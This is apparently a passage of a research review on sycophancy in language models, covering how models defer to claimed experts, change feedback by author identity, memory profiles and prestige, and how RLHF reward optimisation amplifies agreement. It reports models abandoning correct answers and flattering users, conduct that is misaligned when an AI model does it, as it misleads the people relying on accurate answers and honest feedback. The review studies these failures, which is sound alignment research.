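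Earlier research suggested that models may answer less accurately when the user seems less educated. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2023) among the evidence that a model's informativeness can depend on what it infers about the user. Users' self-descriptions made little difference to accuracy in *When Truth Is Overridden*, where the average over seven models was 23.1% with beginners and 23.6% with advanced users. But every prompt in that comparison also contained a wrong opinion, which lowered accuracy for everyone. A user who says she is a novice may also still write like an educated person, so the comparison doesn't settle whether models answer less accurately when a user seems less educated.

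The best evidence on larger commercial models comes from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026). In its tests, the user claimed to be a "domain expert" who was "pretty sure" of a wrong answer to a trivia question. Compared with asking the question alone, this changed the rate of wrong answers by −3.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4, +0.8 for Grok-4.20 and −1.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small fall for GPT-5.4 might be a cautious response to the claim of expertise. It might equally be a cautious response to any user who suggests an answer, and the study had no ordinary user for comparison.

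### When the expert is someone else

Models respond very differently when the user passes on an expert's opinion. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question was followed by a hint that a first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident or board-certified physician "thinks the answer is B". For each question, the hint named the same wrong option regardless of the person's rank. The higher the rank, the more the hint lowered accuracy. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma.

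It is unclear how far accuracy fell. Joswin and colleagues say these results cover only questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the starting point 100%. But they also give a baseline of roughly 60%, which looks like accuracy on all the questions. Llama's accuracy therefore fell by either 85 points or about 45. The order of the ranks is the same with either starting point. For Gemma, the chief resident's hints overturned 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

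An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), has a clearer baseline because it compares each model's accuracy with and without hints. It tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine. One DeepSeek model answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly without hints. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a wrong hint came from a first-year student, 3.3 when it came from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a physician. The drop did not increase with expertise for every model. On law questions, one Gemma model lost 25.4 points when the hint came from a third-year law student but only 21.5 when it came from a law clerk.

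*When Truth Is Overridden* contains the same contrast between users and third parties, although its main conclusion is that expertise doesn't matter. Its researchers also rewrote the self-descriptions in the third person, so that the wrong opinion came from a novice or authority other than the user. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the four models trained to follow instructions agreed with the wrong answer.

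| Model | User is a beginner | User is advanced | Third party is a beginner | Third party is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

A third party's expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 points, while the user's own expertise lowered it by less than four. That drop is in the direction expected under the adaptation account, but agreement didn't fall steadily as the user's expertise rose, since three of the four models agreed even less with users of intermediate skill. In the three models without instruction training, a third party's expertise had no consistent effect.

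Seo and colleagues' results fit this division too. When the user reported that "an expert in this area" had given a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 0.16, the second-largest drop among the 21 wordings. Kumar and Chopra found a larger contrast when they attributed the wrong answer to a "verified source". The rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 79.6 for Grok-4.20, two models that a self-declared expert had barely affected. The source had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

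Current models also respond to credentials. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models. Professors, textbooks and agreeing experts changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually followed the professor. An unqualified third party, such as a friend, had less influence than the user. An outside opinion therefore seems to be influential because of the credential, not simply because it comes from someone other than the user.

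One experiment by Guo and colleagues belongs with these studies of third parties, although they describe it as a test of the user's perceived expertise. After a model had chosen an answer, the user proposed another. In the neutral version, the user asked the model to consider the alternative. In the assertive version, she said she believed it was correct, and in the expert version, she said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested it. The models generally gave way most in the expert version and least in the neutral one. Guo and colleagues present these results as curves without percentages, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with those in the other studies.

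### Why the studies seem to disagree

The strongest explanation for the differing results is who holds the credential, because results vary with this even within a single study, where the models and questions stay the same. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models discount self-declared expertise because any user can claim it. This is plausible and would be sensible behaviour, but the experiments show only that models discount it, not why.

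Joswin and colleagues offer two more reasons why *When Truth Is Overridden* found so little effect. The first is that "board-certified physician" is a recognised rank, whereas the self-descriptions in that paper conveyed only skill. A formal title may well add something, but the same descriptions of skill did change the models' answers when they described a third party. The second is that the user's stated field did not always match the question. Seo and colleagues tested this directly and found that experts whose field matched the question had no more influence than experts whose field did not.

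None of these experiments had a user claim to be a board-certified physician while discussing a medical question. A first-person claim to a specific title could have more effect than a general claim to be an expert, and this would be simple to test.

Seo and colleagues think the difference arises partly because earlier studies often used questions open to dispute, such as who was "the father of physics", where deferring to an expert is reasonable. That can't be the whole explanation, because medical licensing questions have official answers, and Kumar and Chopra found their large effect of a verified source with trivia questions, which Seo and colleagues also mostly used.

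The difficulty of the question matters more. In Seo and colleagues' test, wrong suggestions made the models abandon 12.2% of their right answers on the easiest questions and 43.8% on the hardest. The subject made some difference even at equal difficulty. On the easiest questions, the models abandoned 13% to 16% of their right answers about people, the arts and sport, compared with 9% to 11% of those about geography, history, science and religion.

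Model size doesn't explain why the results of *When Truth Is Overridden* conflict with those of Joswin and colleagues, since both tested Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues found that larger models are better at keeping to right answers, although the improvement levels off at around 10 billion parameters.

Models of the same generation can also differ greatly. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions corrected a mistake, so a high rate isn't all sycophancy. Still, the difference between these two models was far larger than any effect of claiming expertise.

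*When Truth Is Overridden* found that an advanced user had more influence than an equally advanced third party, which conflicts with the finding that the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models gave more weight to outside experts. The newer models are much more capable, and the outside experts in the two studies had different kinds of credentials. The results don't show which of these differences explains the conflict.

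### Yielding when certain and when unsure

Deferring to a physician is often wise. It lowered the model's accuracy here when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong hints, which the model had no way of knowing were wrong. The DeepSeek model that lost 35.6 points from a physician's wrong hints gained 38.1 points from a physician's right ones. If physicians were right nine times out of ten, their hints would raise its accuracy by roughly 31 points (0.9 × 38.1 − 0.1 × 35.6).

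The models in Mammen and colleagues' study also had good reason to accept an expert's help, because they were close to guessing on the mathematics questions. Each question offered five options, and none of the 11 models got more than 36.2% right alone, partly because the researchers recorded each model's answer without letting it work through the problem.

Guo and colleagues therefore tried to separate the two reasons for giving way. Their method, MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation), begins by asking a model the same ten-option question many times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words. They asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and the six other models 100 times. The proportion of replies that choose option a is p(a), and the model's uncertainty is the entropy of these proportions:

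H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum covers every option the model chose at least once. If it chooses the same option every time, H is 0. Suppose it chooses A 75 times and B 25 times in 100 attempts. Then H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), which is 0.31 + 0.50, or about 0.81 bits. An even split would give 1 bit between two options and 2 bits among four.

In the second step, the model sees four of the options and picks one. The researchers then propose a fifth, wrong option and ask the model to keep its answer or switch. Guo and colleagues call switching "pure sycophancy" when H is 0 and "uncertainty-driven conformity" when H is above 0.

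On economics questions, the seven models switched 10.1% of the time on average when certain and 37.6% when unsure. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Uncertainty mattered less on medical diagnosis, where the averages were 29.0% and 39.6%. GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when certain (16.6%) as when unsure (18.1%).

Counting every switch as sycophancy overstates the problem, but usually not by much. The average switching rate across all the economics questions was 12.6%, which is 2.5 points higher than the rate for questions on which the models were certain.

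The name "pure sycophancy" also overstates what the first of these rates measures. In the main experiment, the follow-up message only asks the model to consider an alternative, which nobody claims to believe. A model that switches answers may be giving in to pressure, or it may have taken the message as a hint that its first answer was wrong. An entropy of 0 doesn't show that the model knew the answer either, because it can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

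*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty differently, by how much more probable a model's own answer was than the alternative the user later suggested. The results were less reassuring. When the user objected and named an alternative, most of the assistant-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Uncertainty explains some deference, but a model isn't weighing evidence if it gives up a firm answer as readily as a weak one. These models were smaller than those in Guo and colleagues' study, and here the user openly disagreed.

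In Guo and colleagues' economics results, an expert's endorsement made Mistral and Qwen switch answers more often even when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how switching increased with uncertainty, which is closer to how a careful adviser would treat an expert's opinion.

Uncertainty is another problem for the adaptation account. Specialists tend to ask harder and more obscure questions in their own field than elsewhere. A model can easily have high confidence that the hydrologist chose her river because it had flooded, since that is a familiar statistical mistake. It is likely to have less confidence about the sediment in one particular valley, so it should be more likely to accept her claims about it. If anything, this would make the model less critical of specialists on their own subject.

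### What happens inside the models

Two of the studies looked for signs of the user's claimed expertise in the models' internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. *When Truth Is Overridden* compared these numbers for users who described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. In a late layer of Llama, the three groups were almost identical, with similarities from 0.90 to nearly 1 on a scale where 1 means that two groups point in the same direction. Prompts that gave an opinion without any self-description formed a separate group.

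The researchers conclude that models ignore a user's level because they do not encode it. The overlap fits the behaviour, but the conclusion is too strong. The separate group lacked an introductory sentence, and a difference that large can make smaller ones hard to see. A model might also encode that a user is a beginner without using this to pick an answer from a list, yet this could still affect how warmly it responds to an essay.

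Joswin and colleagues found that a third party's rank clearly affects a model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct option from these activations when there was no hint. For Gemma, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. On questions where the physician's wrong hint changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy fell to about 5% in the later layers. Guessing would have given 25%, so the probe was evidently picking up the physician's option instead of the correct one. Hints from people of lower rank reduced its accuracy less.

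They describe this as erasing the model's knowledge, which is probably too strong. In one of their own examples, Gemma had to reason aloud about a diabetic patient after a physician gave it a wrong hint. It worked out the patient's chemistry correctly, then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning. In that case the hint changed the model's choice, but the model still had the knowledge behind the right answer.

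Later experiments suggest that models handle users and outside sources in partly separate ways. Kumar and Chopra identified the internal signals that accompanied each kind of endorsement in several open models and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source signal cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user signal cut agreement with users by 41.6 points and with sources by 10.8.

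Giving way to users also overlaps somewhat with responding to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 parameters in each of two small models that helped the model give way to users, and set them to zero. The models then became less responsive to reliable sources as well, even when the source was correcting a mistake.

Models seem to learn during pretraining to trust some sources more than others. Yao and colleagues found that every model they tested gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source before it had any training as an assistant. People write as though professors are usually right, and a model that learns to predict their writing could easily pick this up.

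Models may also recognise expertise from writing style, without a stated title. Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without saying who had written them, and recorded how a model's internal activations differed between the two. They report that subtracting this difference made a model perform better when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. If so, models connect expert prose with expert titles, and a model could treat the hydrologist as an expert because of how she writes about floods, even if she never mentions her profession.

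### Deference is not the same as assessment

Models treat self-declared experts no differently from other users, but they defer to outside experts. Neither behavior explains why users would get more criticism in their own field. If a model deferred to a self-declared hydrologist as it does to an outside physician, the hydrologist would get less criticism in hydrology than in other fields.

The few results in the other direction are differences of at most 3.5 points, which a user would notice only by repeating hundreds of questions.

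The tests also provide little evidence that models consider the user's feelings when answering factual questions. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and said in both cases that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief influenced the answers about as much in both cases. On facts, models seem to treat what the user says as information, and often give it too much weight. The adaptation account supposes a more social response, in which the model encourages a beginner and speaks frankly to a colleague.

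That kind of tailoring could still occur when a user submits work, since the models in these experiments had no draft to assess or praise. Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind both giving way on facts and overpraising work, but found no consistent evidence of one. A model that ignores a claim to expertise when answering trivia might therefore still mark the same essay differently depending on the expertise its author claims.

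## How feedback changes with what the model knows about the author

Researchers can test whether a model judges the author along with the work by showing it the same text several times and changing only what it learns about the author. Any consistent change in the feedback must then come from that information.

### Liking, disliking and authorship

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each assistant to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, on 300 short arguments and on 400 poems. Language models wrote the arguments and poems, and the model that wrote the arguments was told to hide a serious logical error in each.

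In the baseline version, the user only asked for comments. In each of the other versions, she added that she really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 compared the comment from each of these versions with the baseline comment on the same text and picked the more positive one. Feedback positivity is the percentage of texts for which GPT-4 picked the comment from the other version over the baseline. If the user's remark made no difference, positivity would be about 50%.

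The assistants often gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative feedback when she disliked it. This happened with poetry and even with mathematics, where answers can be checked. In one example, Claude 2 read a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. When the user liked the explanation, Claude called it a strong scientific argument. When she disliked it, Claude said it had a "flawed premise" and wrongly denied that sunlight is a mixture of all the visible colours.

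Harsh feedback can therefore be sycophantic too, and the criticism users get in their own field isn't necessarily honest. But the score records only which of two comments was warmer. It doesn't measure how much warmer, or whether either comment suited the quality of the work, so it can't be used to calculate how many marks a piece of work was inflated by.

The experiment also suggests how the asymmetry could arise without the model knowing the user's expertise. The hydrologist can be certain that the official flood estimate is wrong and still find her draft clumsy, because she knows what a good hydrology paper looks like. She has no such standard for her essay on *Hamlet* and may submit it with some excitement. A model that copied her attitude would criticise the draft and praise the essay. But many people apologise for their work in subjects they don't know, which would have the opposite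 effect. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested newer models on profound-sounding statements, but in every prompt the user claimed to have written them, so the results can't show how much that claim contributed to the praise.

### Describing the student

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested how a model's feedback on a student's essay changes when the model is told something about the student. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) took the role of an English teacher and commented on passages in each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about whether a face-like landform on Mars is natural. The researchers then added one sentence to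 the instructions, saying for example that the student was Black, had a learning disability or was unmotivated, and collected new comments on the same essays.

Tan and colleagues conclude from word lists and a reading of the models' comments that Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled students received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. When the student had a learning disability, the models used words such as "great", "let's" and "easier" more often, and "reasoning", "analysis" and "vague" less often. Comments to unmotivated students used "love" and "interesting" more often, while comments to motivated students more often discussed clarity, structure and grammar.

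To estimate the size of these shifts, they calculated what share of the feedback for each group came from its 20 most distinctive words, ignoring very common words and words about the essay topic. The table gives that share when the model knew nothing about the student, and the change in percentage points when it had a description of them.

| Description of the student | Share without a description (%) | Change with this description | Change with the contrasting description |
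|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.8 | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | +3.3 | none tested |
| English language learner | 4.9 | +3.8 | none tested |
| Below academic standards | 10.6 | +2.4 | −4.3 (above standards) |
| Black | 1.0 | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4 | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |

Tan and colleagues chose each group's words for being more common in that group's feedback, so some increase in their share was guaranteed. The size of the increase is more informative: mentioning a learning disability doubled the share, while saying that the student was female raised it by about a tenth. Only some of these words are praise, however, and the list for English learners consists mostly of words about grammar and spelling. The study did not separately count compliments or criticisms, and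 no expert judged which version of the feedback an essay deserved.

Students described as falling below academic standards got short, blunt corrections that used "error", "unclear" and "should" more often. This description is the closest to being a beginner, for which the adaptation account predicts encouragement. For the same essays, students described as exceeding the standards got words like "excellent" and "compelling", along with gently worded suggestions. Tan and colleagues nevertheless list high achievers in their discussion among the students whom the models treated as able to take direct criticism, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

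A model may have taken "does not meet academic standards" as a hint that the essay was bad and looked for mistakes. The sentences about motivation and disability are more about what support a student needs. If this explains the difference, models soften their feedback for authors who seem discouraged or vulnerable, but not for those who only lack skill. The hydrologist is a confident adult who knows little about *Hamlet*, so it isn't clear that she would get gentler feedback.

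The prompt also invited tailoring by asking for feedback that would best address the student's needs. The models adjusted much less without an explicit description. A first name associated with a race or gender produced smaller, inconsistent shifts, and the students' real characteristics and the quality of their essays often had about a tenth of the effect of an explicit description. This is a problem for the adaptation account, because the hydrologist rarely tells an assistant how much she knows, so the model would have to infer it from her writing. But the essays all came from children of about the same age, and the difference between a specialist's prose and a beginner's is probably easier to detect. Current models are also much more capable than the four in this study.

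### Naming the author's university

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the author's university, a cue closer to professional standing. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten papers from the journal *PNAS* as an editor or a specialist reviewer. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states, and also submitted it without an author. Repeating this with 40 names produced 402,500 replies.

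Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. On average, the model, as reviewer, recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often for papers with a named author than for anonymous ones, a drop of about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Prestige had a smaller effect on rejection, and most of it disappeared after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

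The experiment tested one small model on papers that a leading journal had already published, so it provides no evidence about weak work. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) notes that the preference is weak or statistically insignificant in some settings, especially for open-source models.

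Where models favor authors with better credentials, the effect is the opposite of what users report. A hydrologist who mentions that she works at a famous institute should get a kinder assessment of her flood paper. But a university's prestige isn't the same as expertise in a particular subject. The same Harvard affiliation accompanied papers in mathematics, microbiology and political science, and it could equally raise the model's opinion of an essay on *Hamlet*.

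In both of these experiments, the model assessed work by someone other than the user. If credentials affect feedback as they affect answers to factual questions, a hydrologist who describes herself will shift the feedback less than an editor or teacher who describes someone else.

Howell and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers even after they removed the names, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. They had to reword the titles and abstracts. Experiments that rely on a model not knowing the author should therefore use unpublished work.

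### Personal detail in advice and debate

An assistant that remembers its users may know much more about them than a name and a university. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had GPT-4o write 500 personas from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education, intelligence and agreeableness. Nine models answered the same message with and without a persona. GPT-4o-mini read each pair of replies and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If the persona made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would pick the personalised reply half the time.

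On requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was judged more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of how the user framed the problem in only 26.8%. Personal detail made the replies gentler but more likely to question the user's assumptions. In debates, where the model defended a position and the user then agreed or disagreed, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal detail makes a model more independent when giving advice and more accommodating when debating.

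The evidence for accommodation in debate is fairly good. Neutral text of no personal relevance did not change one model's openness, while basic demographic facts alone clearly raised it. The evidence about models as advisers is weaker. In a second set of advice questions, from people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, the persona changed neither how far the models accepted the user's framing (50.9%) nor how they assigned blame (50.3%). In the first set, the researchers had removed the background from each question, so the persona was nearly all the information the model had about the user and may simply have supplied material for questioning the problem.

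Kelley and Riedl also had one model argue with a copy of itself for ten rounds. Telling the defender about its opponent's persona did not significantly change how often it switched sides. The defender switched more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. That may be ordinary persuasion, since relevant experience can be a good reason to change one's mind.

These results are relevant to the asymmetry only if users take different roles in different fields. They may well do so, since people tend to argue for claims in their own field and ask for help outside it. The hydrologist would then debate the model about floods and ask its advice on *Hamlet*, so personal detail would make the model yield more on floods and question her more on *Hamlet*, which is the reverse of what users complain about. However, the personas did not specify a field of expertise, and none of the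 tasks involved assessing a piece of work.

### Profiles and memory

The personas in that study were invented, whereas *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used the chat histories of 38 American students, who each sent GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts. Each conflict was adapted from a Reddit post, and readers had judged the post's author to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

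Each model answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from that conversation. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies with no history and the change in percentage points with each kind of history.

| Model | No history (%) | Whole conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
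| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

Two other findings count against the explanation that the models agreed more because they knew the user better. Adding conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Students also rated how well two of the models had understood their personality, and higher ratings did not go with more agreement. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may account for much of their effect.

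In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's profile from that of any added text. They built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that invite agreement. About a fifth concern the user's own output, and the rest concern facts, moral questions, the nature of AI and the user's beliefs about herself. The researchers wrote each message for a particular synthetic persona and labelled in advance whether its claim was sound, so they could count only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On a sample of 299 replies, their automatic grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

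In tests of 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The average rate without a profile was roughly 22%, so this is an increase of about a third. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

A profile of a different persona had little effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, but another study found that unrelated conversations made some models more sycophantic. The two studies used different models, filler and tasks, any of which could explain the conflict. They agree more closely that a short profile of the user usually has more effect than a long conversation. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the profile's effect fell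 from 6.97 points to 3.87 when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

The difference between matching and non-matching profiles does not directly test the asymmetry, because a non-matching profile described a different person rather than the same person writing about an unfamiliar subject. If a matching profile did mean that the user was writing about her own field, the result would imply that models defer to the hydrologist more on floods than on *Hamlet*, contrary to the complaints. The average also pools messages about the user's own work with messages about everything else, and it measures agreement rather than praise.

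Another of their results could contribute to the pattern. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A scientist used to peer review may invite objections to her flood argument but be less open to them on an essay she wrote for pleasure, and she would then get more criticism in her own field. If she is more defensive about hydrology than about *Hamlet*, the effect would reverse.

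### Crossing the author's field with the subject

Models clearly do adjust feedback to the person. But these experiments varied the author's attitude, identity, university or personality, and none varied the user's field against the field of the work. That would require at least two authors and two texts. Suppose that researchers submit the flood argument and the *Hamlet* essay twice each, once as the work of a hydrologist and once as the work of a Shakespeare scholar. Write M(h, flood) for the mark that the flood argument gets when the model believes the hydrologist wrote it, and so on for the other three. The average advantage of writing outside one's field is then

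D = ½ × {[M(h, *Hamlet*) − M(s, *Hamlet*)] + [M(s, flood) − M(h, flood)]}

Each bracket compares two marks for the same text, so differences in subject, precision and quality cancel out. Any general preference for one of the authors also cancels out. If the model added five marks to everything by the scholar, the first bracket would fall by five and the second would rise by five.

Suppose the hydrologist gets 80 for the *Hamlet* essay and 55 for the flood argument, as in the earlier example, and the scholar gets 70 and 65 for the same texts. Then D = ½ × (10 + 10) = 10. With the experts' earlier marks of 45 for the essay and 50 for the argument, the hydrologist's asymmetry is still 30 and the scholar's is 15 − 25 = −10, so their average is also 10. The average always equals D because the experts' marks cancel, so the test doesn't need expert markers. The model's response to the author accounts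 for 10 of the 30 marks in the hydrologist's asymmetry, and the other 20 come from the texts.

An experiment in which the author merely claims expertise might find no effect, even if models respond to better evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave some of their personas a record of performance. For example, a persona with an expected ability of 0.25 in arithmetic came with a chat history in which she had answered a quarter of the earlier questions correctly. They did this only for the three subjects with checkable answers. For *Hamlet*, the equivalent would be a history of good or poor remarks about other plays, which researchers would have to write and literature teachers would have to grade.

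## How training on human preferences rewards agreement and praise

Most of the researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed sycophancy mainly on learning from human preferences. This explanation is right only if people at least slightly favour replies that agree with or praise the user, and training turns that preference into model behaviour. The second condition follows from the mathematics of RLHF, but the evidence for the first is weaker than people generally think.

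### From a rater's choice to a reward

A rater's choice records only which of two replies she liked better, but training needs a number for each reply. Developers usually get one from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every reply a reward, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

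Here σ is the same logistic function as in SyPr. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply with a reward 0.5 higher than the other's wins about 62% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins about 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until the chances it predicts match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the hydrologist's *Hamlet* essay, one that calls it perceptive and one that points out that it quotes nothing from the play. If 62 raters in 100 choose the compliment, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the criticism. The score doesn't show whether they chose it because they found it kinder, better written or more accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that collecting more choices wouldn't remove a bias that the raters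 share, because only their differences from one another average out.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For each message, they look for the mix of replies, π, that maximises

average reward under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the starting model's mix of replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it, and is the average of log(π/π₀) over the replies that π produces. β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

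Suppose the hydrologist makes a mistaken claim. The starting model agrees with her in 30% of its replies and corrects her in 70%. Agreeable replies get a reward of 1.0, corrective replies get 0.5, and β is 2. The agreeable replies have a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22, and the corrective replies have a weight of 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90. After training, the model agrees with her in 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54%, of its replies.

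Raters prefer agreement in only 62% of comparisons, but training on that preference has turned a model that usually corrects her into one that usually agrees. The penalty keeps it from agreeing even more often. When the model agrees 54% of the time, the average reward is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.06, which leaves 0.71. Agreeing every time would raise the reward to 1.0 and the penalty to 0.60, leaving 0.40, which is less than the 0.65 the model received before training.

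Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. Take any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't show. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that show it, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over those replies, and m₀ the same average over the others. Training changes the share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12, or 0.24, which raises the share from 30% to 54%. Sycophancy rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If optimisation is weak, this means that agreeable replies get a higher average reward than corrective ones.

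With stronger optimisation, the average reward for agreement can wrongly predict whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose that nine-tenths of the agreeable replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth flatter the user so blatantly that they win only 1% of the time. The average reward is then 0.09 lower for agreement than for correction, but with β at 2 the share of agreeable replies would still rise from 30% to about 46%, because training would eliminate the blatant flattery and make the other agreeable replies more common. Raters who reject blatant flattery can therefore still train a model to flatter subtly.

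The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model gives the two kinds of reply equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. With the rewards and strength of the first example, a model that agreed with the hydrologist 1% of the time would end up agreeing 2.7% of the time. But a low starting rate doesn't always keep agreement rare. With β at 10, the same model would end up agreeing 60% of the time.

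The theorem also applies to praise, and it suggests how training could make models more generous in interpretive subjects. A capable starting model will almost always identify a wrong answer in chemistry, which leaves training little to amplify. Its initial responses to an essay on *Hamlet* probably vary much more, so training could change them a lot even if raters only slightly preferred compliments. The subject account could then be right even if raters liked praise equally in every subject. Nobody appears to have tested this by measuring how much a starting model's responses vary between subjects.

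Training could produce the pattern the adaptation account describes only if it rewarded praise for weak work more when the author seemed to be a beginner. Raters might well prefer more praise in those cases, because encouraging beginners is often good teaching.

### Testing the theorem

In their experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested only agreement. They used questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's, and generated 128 replies to each. They instructed the model to support the user's position in half of the replies and to correct the user in the other half. They then scored the replies with public reward models that other developers had trained on people's choices.

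On roughly 30–40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than responses that corrected her. The proportion was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when she tentatively suggested one.

Replies that corrected the user therefore received higher rewards on most questions. To test whether these differences predict behaviour, the researchers had a version of Llama 3 write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement received the higher reward, and less often on the others, as the theorem predicts. The same Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

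The share of questions on which the reward models scored agreement higher may be overestimated, because a model instructed to support the user also writes in a more encouraging style. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge that the higher scores may have been for the style rather than the agreement. Agreeing also wasn't always a mistake, since one of their example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

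### Whether people prefer agreement

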